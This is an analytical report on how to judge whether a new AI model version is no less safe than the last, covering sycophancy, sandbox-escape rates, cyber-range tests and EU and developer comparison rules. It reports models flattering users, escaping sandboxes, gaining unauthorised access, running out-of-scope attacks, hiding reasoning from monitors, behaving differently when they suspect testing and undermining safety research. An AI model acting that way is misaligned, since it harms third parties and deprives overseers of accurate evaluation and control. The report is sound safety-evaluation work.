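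Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

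A larger trial would not have solved the problem, because it would only have measured approval more precisely, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also used approval in training, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so testing changes separately isn't enough to show that a retrained model is at least as good as the last one.

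A small trial could have missed some rare harms anyway. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. As an illustration, suppose the update led one user in 10,000 to do something dangerous. A trial with 5,000 users would have a 61 percent chance of including no such case, while a release to everyone would produce about 50,000. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when it can't measure them well.

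### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm because their aims or behaviour are misaligned. The rating was "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low", one step worse, for Opus 5.5 in September. Anyone who compared only the ratings would conclude that the newer model was more dangerous.

Anthropic's reasons don't support that conclusion. In July, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying signs of misalignment. The EU's rule on similarly safe models relies on this kind of comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" in August. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic repeats the new rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent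 disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the new rating in the card for Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

The incidents behind the change involved earlier models. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). So the rating rose because Anthropic had learned something about existing models, and it would probably have rated Opus 5 "low" as well if it had reassessed that model in September. The July rating was especially vulnerable to such a change because it depended on Fable 5's rating. When a developer revises the rating of a model it uses for comparison, it should revisit every rating derived from that one.

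The scale seems to have stayed the same. In the August report, Anthropic lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but no new scale for misalignment. However, each rating covers a wide range of risk, so the risk had been rising while the rating stayed at "very low". Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 that rating in June, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar qualification for Opus 5, whose risk was "higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

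In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the same blogger, thezvi, complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying what result would put a model over a threshold. He tentatively accepts the "low" rating itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also questioned the *Risk Report*'s method while agreeing that the risk is low. Even a correct rating can be too coarse to show which of two versions is safer.

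Anthropic has a better test for ranking the models. It ran five of them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an AI system away from other computers. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

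| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic originally rated Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, "very low", and it rates Mythos 5.2 "low". The two measures can move in opposite directions because the test covers one kind of behaviour, while the rating also reflects how uncertain Anthropic is.

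With 1,800 scenarios, chance can easily explain the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent, but not the gaps between Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and the three newer models. One reason to doubt the most recent improvement is that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

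### Better on one test, worse on another

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it, with supporting numbers, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, AISI reported, also with numbers, that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in a simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
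| OpenAI: exceeded the permitted scope on a hard or impossible task | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The AISI figures come from Help Net Security, which also reports that GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed such an attack. OpenAI gives the results of its scope test, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact flag counts. If the tasks were independent, the difference between 34 and 73 flags is unlikely to be due to chance.

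These tests measure different things. AISI counted only completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model's failed attempts would not count. Some of Astra's increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. The increase still matters to a principal, because greater skill also makes a successful attack more likely in real use.

AISI also kept the test the same for all three models, but only Astra received its automatic reply to requests for permission. According to Help Net Security, Astra frequently asked permission to carry out an attack. The reply was that it should decide for itself, which Astra sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. It considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

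OpenAI's count of flags has a different weakness, because it includes only misbehaviour that the monitoring detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. If, to use invented percentages, the monitoring caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40 percent of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and the improvement would almost disappear. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and Astra may not try in ordinary work. Even so, Socket notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords, although its total was lower.

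The 0 percent comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Such a test is good for checking whether a developer has fixed a known fault, but it is less informative about other faults, particularly if the developer has trained the model to avoid the known one. AISI also designed its test with past incidents in mind, and it says that finding failures unseen in earlier models is an "urgent and open technical question".

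Someone who wants ordinary coding help should probably give more weight to the 54,218 coding tasks, because those tasks resemble their own work. Someone who wants a model for security work with the filters off has more reason to worry about AISI's result. Neither set of figures shows that one version is safer for every use.

### Why a series of scores breaks

To track risk from version to version, testers need scores that keep measuring the same thing. Such a series of scores often doesn't last long, partly because models become too capable for the tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing models' hacking ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in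 all 11 attempts that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Zero Energy measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, but ability is part of the risk. The test separates Sol from the two newer models but can't separate those two by success rate. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78 percent, and 11 out of 11 with one as low as 76 percent. The two models still differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A test of bad behaviour also can't show improvement once a model scores 0 percent, as Astra did on OpenAI's scope test, because no later version can score better.

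Testers also change their tests to correct mistakes. An error in the set-up of Zero Energy gave the models more access to the network than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will fix this and test models from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. The new test should be better, but if a future model does worse on it than GPT-6.2 Astra did on the old one, the scores alone won't show whether the model is less capable or the test is harder. Comparisons also depend on the computing budget, because AISI has found that allowing agents more computation changes their measured ability and how fast AI appears to advance.

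Changing the judge can make a system look safer when it hasn't changed. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 90 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of harmless ones, so A scored 1.18 percent when 0.2 percent of its answers were harmful. If the testers switch to a better judge, which flags 95 percent of harmful answers and 0.5 percent of harmless ones, the same system scores 0.69 percent and appears about 40 percent safer.

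The product around the model changes as well. In early testing, Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55 percent fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless, but the number of blocks alone can't show this. Fable 5.2 also passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, whereas Fable 5 passed them to Opus 4.8. A score for the whole product therefore depends partly on a second model, which can change even if the first doesn't. Permissions also affect the comparison. If the principal lets the new version of A deploy code without a reviewer, a higher rate of faulty releases may be due more to the missing reviewer than to A.

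### Repairing the series

When the test has changed between versions, the simplest fix is to run the old version on the new test. Suppose a chatbot failed 4 percent of the cases in last year's test, and its successor fails 8 percent of the cases in this year's. The old chatbot might also fail 8 percent of this year's cases, in which case the change in the test would explain the increase.

| | Last year's test | This year's test |
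|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4% | 10% |
| New version | not run | 8% |

The new version fails a fifth less often than the old one on the new, harder test. AISI made the same kind of comparison when it gave Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 the same simulation. Such comparisons are possible only while the developer keeps old versions available with their original safeguards and settings. OpenAI needed the previous version of GPT-4o for a more urgent reason, which was to have a version to roll back to.

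Testers who can't rerun an old version can reuse some of the old test's items in the new test. If 200 of 1,000 items appear in both tests, the scores on those 200 are comparable, provided that the judge and the other conditions haven't changed. This comparison is less precise, because the standard error on 200 items is about 2.2 times as large as on 1,000. The shared items also have to stay secret. If they leak into a model's training data, or developers tune new versions to pass them, scores will improve faster than behaviour does.

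OpenAI says it tests new models against jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, found in earlier rounds. Software engineers call this regression testing. It can show that an old fault has come back, but a clean result doesn't rule out a new one. The GPT-4o update, for example, failed in a way that OpenAI had no launch test for. A series of tests therefore needs a fixed part, for comparison with the past, and a part that testers renew to look for new faults. They should report the two separately, because a combined score would change whenever they changed the second part.

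Freezing the judge means keeping the same judge model, instructions and grading rules. This prevents the false improvement from 1.18 to 0.69 percent, but a frozen judge can still make different errors on a new model, so testers should also check some of each version's answers by hand. If they have to replace the judge, they can have the new one grade saved answers from the old version. This saves the expense of running the old version again and is possible even after the developer has withdrawn it.

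Comparing each version only with the one before is also risky, because errors accumulate. Suppose each comparison estimates the ratio between two versions' failure rates with a standard error of about 20 percent. After five updates, the estimated ratio between the newest version and the original could be 2.4 times too high or too low. Using the same old version as the reference system every time avoids this, until the models become so different that a test suited to one is too easy or too hard for the other.

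A principal can test each new version on her own work by saving a set of past tasks and giving them to it before she adopts it. Live use would be too slow. At 1,000 tasks a month, she would need about two years with the new version to detect that an update had halved A's rate of faulty releases, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Saved tasks can run in parallel, and giving the same ones to both versions usually reduces the number she needs.

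### Lower risk per task, more harm in total

Suppose a well-tested update halves A's delegation risk, from $15 to $7.50 per task. The new version is also faster and cheaper, so the principal gives it 10,000 tasks a month instead of 1,000.

| | Old A | New A |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation risk per task | $15 | $7.50 |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $15,000 | $75,000 |
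| Average time between breaches | 83 years | 17 years |

Total harm is the harm per task times the number of tasks, so halving the rate while doing ten times as many tasks gives five times the harm. The update would have had to cut the risk per task by 90 percent to keep the total from rising. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's rate was 34 flags per 54,218 tasks. If it kept that rate but did ten times as many tasks as Sol, it would produce 340 flags, compared with Sol's 73.

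Growth on this scale is plausible because new versions often do the same work for less money. On AISI's simulated network, a median run with GPT-6 Astra cost about two and a half times as much as one with GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who wanted to attack real companies and could get past the safeguards would benefit from the lower price as much as an honest customer.

Whether the fivefold increase is bad depends on what would have happened to the other 9,000 tasks without the update. If the old A would have done them anyway, at $15 of harm each, the update has saved the principal $75,000 a month. If nobody would have done them, the update has added harm, which she has to weigh against the value of the extra work. Someone choosing a version for a fixed workload needs the risk per task. An insurer that covers every user of A, or a public body that has to deal with the breaches, needs the total, and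 can calculate it only if the developer publishes how many tasks each version performs.

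## What do developers and regulators accept as proof that a system is no less safe?

A principal who wrongly decides that a new version is no less safe than the old one suffers much of the resulting harm herself. Developers and regulators make the same kind of decision about models with millions of users. A favourable comparison can allow a developer to skip outside tests, or give it a reason to weaken its safeguards.

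### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by another suitable method. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

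Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code must test it, have qualified independent evaluators test it too if the provider can find any, and decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The provider then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code lifts some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

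The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The Code names four that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To serve as the reference for one of them, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has passed the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
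- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to that risk. The provider may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
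- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think it has risen.

The provider must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The Code sets no figure for any of these conditions, including how small a margin is negligible, how many benchmarks are needed or what level of confidence is required. The provider makes a yes-or-no judgement for each risk, which the AI Office can check.

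A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. Because the benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than how often it misbehaves, a more capable model would normally fail the comparison even if it misbehaved much less often. The rule therefore mainly helps providers of smaller or weaker models. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Sonnet 5, which it judged much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are more capable models. That decision concerned Anthropic's choice of safeguards, not its duties under the Code.

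| Duty | When the provider is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months (most capable models only) | The model qualifies for every systemic risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report | The model qualifies |
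| Publish a summary of the provider's safety framework | All the provider's models qualify |

The provider still has to test the model itself and justify the comparison in its Model Report. But the exemption removes the outside evaluators, who would have been well placed to find errors in the comparison. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another reference or take on the full duties, which is a long time when companies replace their models every few months.

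### How small is negligible?

Suppose a provider uses ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and the new model and the reference would both answer 70 percent correctly in the long run. By chance, the new model will score higher on about half the benchmarks, and the probability that it scores higher on none is about 0.1 percent. If the provider ignores differences of up to 4 percentage points, that probability rises to about 78 percent. Whether an equally capable model qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on a margin that the Code does not specify.

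If a provider could call a difference negligible whenever it is not statistically significant, less informative tests would be easier to pass. A gap of about 4 points on a benchmark would count as negligible with 1,000 questions, and a gap of about 13 points would with 100.

Medical researchers avoid this problem with non-inferiority trials. They decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be, and accept it only if the confidence interval rules out a larger difference. In the invented example, the principal could require evidence that the updated A's rate of faulty releases is at most 0.05 percentage points above the old rate of 0.2 percent. If the two rates are equal, she needs about 99,000 tasks with each version for an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the new rate is within this limit. The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025),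 a copy of the official document, lists large samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask a provider for such a calculation.

### Whose models can a provider compare?

The Code assumes that a provider knows enough about any model it developed itself. It assumes the same of another model only if the provider has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). Companies with closed models don't give their parameters to rivals, so in practice a provider can use its own models as references, and perhaps an open model if enough is known about it. For comparisons, the glossary defines "model" as a single version, so two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards need separate comparisons.

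The Code's rule for protecting models against theft makes it easier to rely on a comparison with someone else's model. A provider need not meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. This comparison also has a yes-or-no answer and no numerical margin.

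No provider appears to have said publicly that it has used the "similarly safe or safer" rule since enforcement began on 2 August 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has, because providers send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a qualifying model. METR (2025) included a section on the rule in its template for developers' safety frameworks, which suggests it expected some developers to need that section.

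The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned independent evaluations and monitoring after release, areas that include duties the rule can lift. A provider that had relied on the rule would probably have had to defend its comparison. The Commission has not named the recipients.

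Even with full access to the reports, the AI Office will find it hard to compare providers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes this to differences in their test methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that providers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy could show why two providers' results differ, though it would not make those results comparable.

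Outside readers can also notice what a developer's summary plays down. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights an AISI test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to evaluate it. Anthropic reported this result, but the analysts thought it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. The seriousness of a sevenfold increase depends on the starting rate. Even so, the EU rule would treat it as a known difference in the model's tendencies, and a provider would have to explain why it didn't materially raise the risk of losing control.

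### Matching a less careful competitor

Developers also compare their models with competitors' models. A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which can be a world without AI, the models of 2023, the developer's own previous model or a rival's current one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, at least six of which explicitly or implicitly considered competitors' models.

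| Developer and date of framework | How other models enter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that overall risk did not rise meaningfully. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
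| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It could adjust security if its model was not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open models. |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models. |

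The wording that Williams and colleagues quote from Anthropic and Google DeepMind is no longer current. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (2026) lists an Anthropic framework from May 2026 and a Google DeepMind framework from April 2026. It still lists OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

The clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards leave the developer itself to make a yes-or-no judgement. Anthropic's clause relied on the added risk being "small" and OpenAI's on its not being "meaningful", but neither clause gave a figure. Outsiders can check the decision only if the developer publishes its evidence, and only to the extent that it does. OpenAI promised to publish its evidence.

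The argument for these clauses is clearest for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from an unguarded rival, refusing him prevents nothing, while the safeguards still cost money and inconvenience honest users. But this is true only if every criminal knows about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a guarded model, and only 70 would find and use the unguarded one after a refusal. The safeguards still stop the other 30, who would get help if the developer removed the safeguards to match its rival. An attacker may also achieve more with two unguarded models than with either alone, if the models have different strengths.

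The argument is much weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users, whatever another company's chatbot does. If two companies with a million users each have equally unsafe chatbots, twice as many people are exposed as when only one does. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, adding a second can roughly double the total risk, and interactions between the models could raise it further.

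Before relying on such a clause, a developer also has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as the developer thinks and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers struggle to judge capability even in their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that required them. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, and a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to underestimate its rivals' safeguards.

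### Small increases that add up

Total expected harm can rise even when every developer judges its own contribution correctly. Suppose ten developers each cause $10 million of expected harm a year, and each may weaken its safeguards as long as this raises the total by no more than 10 percent. Each could then double its own expected harm, and if all ten did, the total would double to $200 million.

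| Developers that have weakened their safeguards | Total expected harm a year | Increase caused by the latest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | |
| 1 | $110 million | 10.0% |
| 2 | $120 million | 9.1% |
| 5 | $150 million | 7.1% |
| 10 | $200 million | 5.3% |

Every developer passes the test, and the later ones pass more easily because the total they compare themselves with has grown. They could then repeat the process. If the first developer doubled its share from $20 million to $40 million, the total would rise from $200 million to $220 million, again a 10 percent increase. After a second full round, the total would be $400 million.

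Measuring every increase against the original $100 million would stop this. Once the first developer had used up the 10 percent, no other could weaken its safeguards. But somebody would have to track the total and decide who could use the allowance, and no developer has the information or authority to do that. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would help a little by keeping it from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards almost as much as the least careful one did.

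Comparative tests are common in other industries. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. That principle sets a minimum, but the clauses about competitors let a developer do worse than before. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also warn that a developer might not escape liability by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. Some courts hold each contributor responsible even when no single one could have prevented the damage.

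### A numerical limit on risk

A limit on the risk itself would stay the same if a competitor became careless. The research assistant's monthly budget was such a limit, and so was the failure probability that Butler and Finelli considered for aircraft software. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to show that its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe.

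The Code of Practice does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a range of percentages and euros. They also write their own criteria for what is acceptable and justify them to the AI Office. Two providers with the same estimate could therefore make opposite decisions while both following their own criteria.

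The main argument for a numerical limit is that it would settle the acceptable level of risk before a developer has a finished model to sell. Elected governments could set the limit, instead of the companies that profit from the models. A regulator could also add up several developers' risks, which it can't do when they are described only in words. If each developer in the example had a fixed limit of $10 million a year, none could double its share. The total would still rise if new developers entered the market, so a limit for each developer doesn't by itself limit the risk to society.

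The main argument against such a limit is that nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe precisely enough to apply it. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at 1 in 30,000 per year, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000, so the model could be on either side of a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the regulator requires that no part of the range exceed the limit, the developer needs a best estimate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. That rule would also penalise developers for admitting uncertainty, because one that claimed to know the risk to within a factor of two would pass with an estimate of 1 in 30,000.

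The objection is stronger against a numerical limit that alone decides whether a system is released than against a published estimate that outside reviewers can dispute. Small changes in the assumptions behind the number can reverse the limit's yes-or-no answer, so an independent body would have to check the number.

### Capability levels as a substitute

Developers mostly avoid the problem by setting capability thresholds. If a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer must apply stronger safeguards before releasing it. The Code builds on this approach by requiring providers to define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Providers may also use the model's tendencies or risk estimates to define the tiers.

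Capabilities are easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, because testers can give a model a difficult task and see whether it succeeds. But two models at the same capability level can carry very different risks. A and B can both deploy code and reach customer data, so a test of those abilities would put them at the same level, even though B causes breaches twice as often. The levels rank models coarsely by capability and give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model needs more safeguards. The developer usually makes that decision, and under the Code, the AI Office and any outside evaluators can examine it.

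Some capability levels also depend on what else is available. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools. As those tools improve, the same model adds less, so it could drop below the threshold without becoming less capable. Under a literal reading of Meta's test, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it is essential to an attack. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither is essential and neither reaches the threshold, although either would if it were the only such model.

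### What insurers could reveal

An insurer has a financial reason to estimate risk correctly, because it loses money if it charges too little for a dangerous system and loses customers if it charges too much for a safe one. Premiums that differed between AI systems would therefore be useful evidence, but no insurer of AI agents appears to publish premiums or loss data by system.

In the invented example, a single principal can't collect enough tasks in her lifetime to distinguish A's breach rate from B's. An insurer that covered 1,000 firms using A and 1,000 using B, each with 1,000 tasks a month, would have enough tasks in about two years. By then, both systems would probably have been updated several times, and the insurer would have to decide how much of the record still applied to the current versions.

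Even accurate prices would not rank A and B as most people expect. Their expected losses are equal, so an insurer with thousands of independent customers would charge about the same for each, before its own costs and profit. It might charge more for B if one flaw could cause breaches at many firms at once, because it would then need larger reserves. A premium also depends on the customer's permissions and reviewers, the policy's exclusions and the most the insurer will pay. A firm could get a lower premium simply because it keeps its agent away from customer data. To show that the system itself was safer, insurers would need to publish claims and task volume for each version, separated by the kind of access the agents had.
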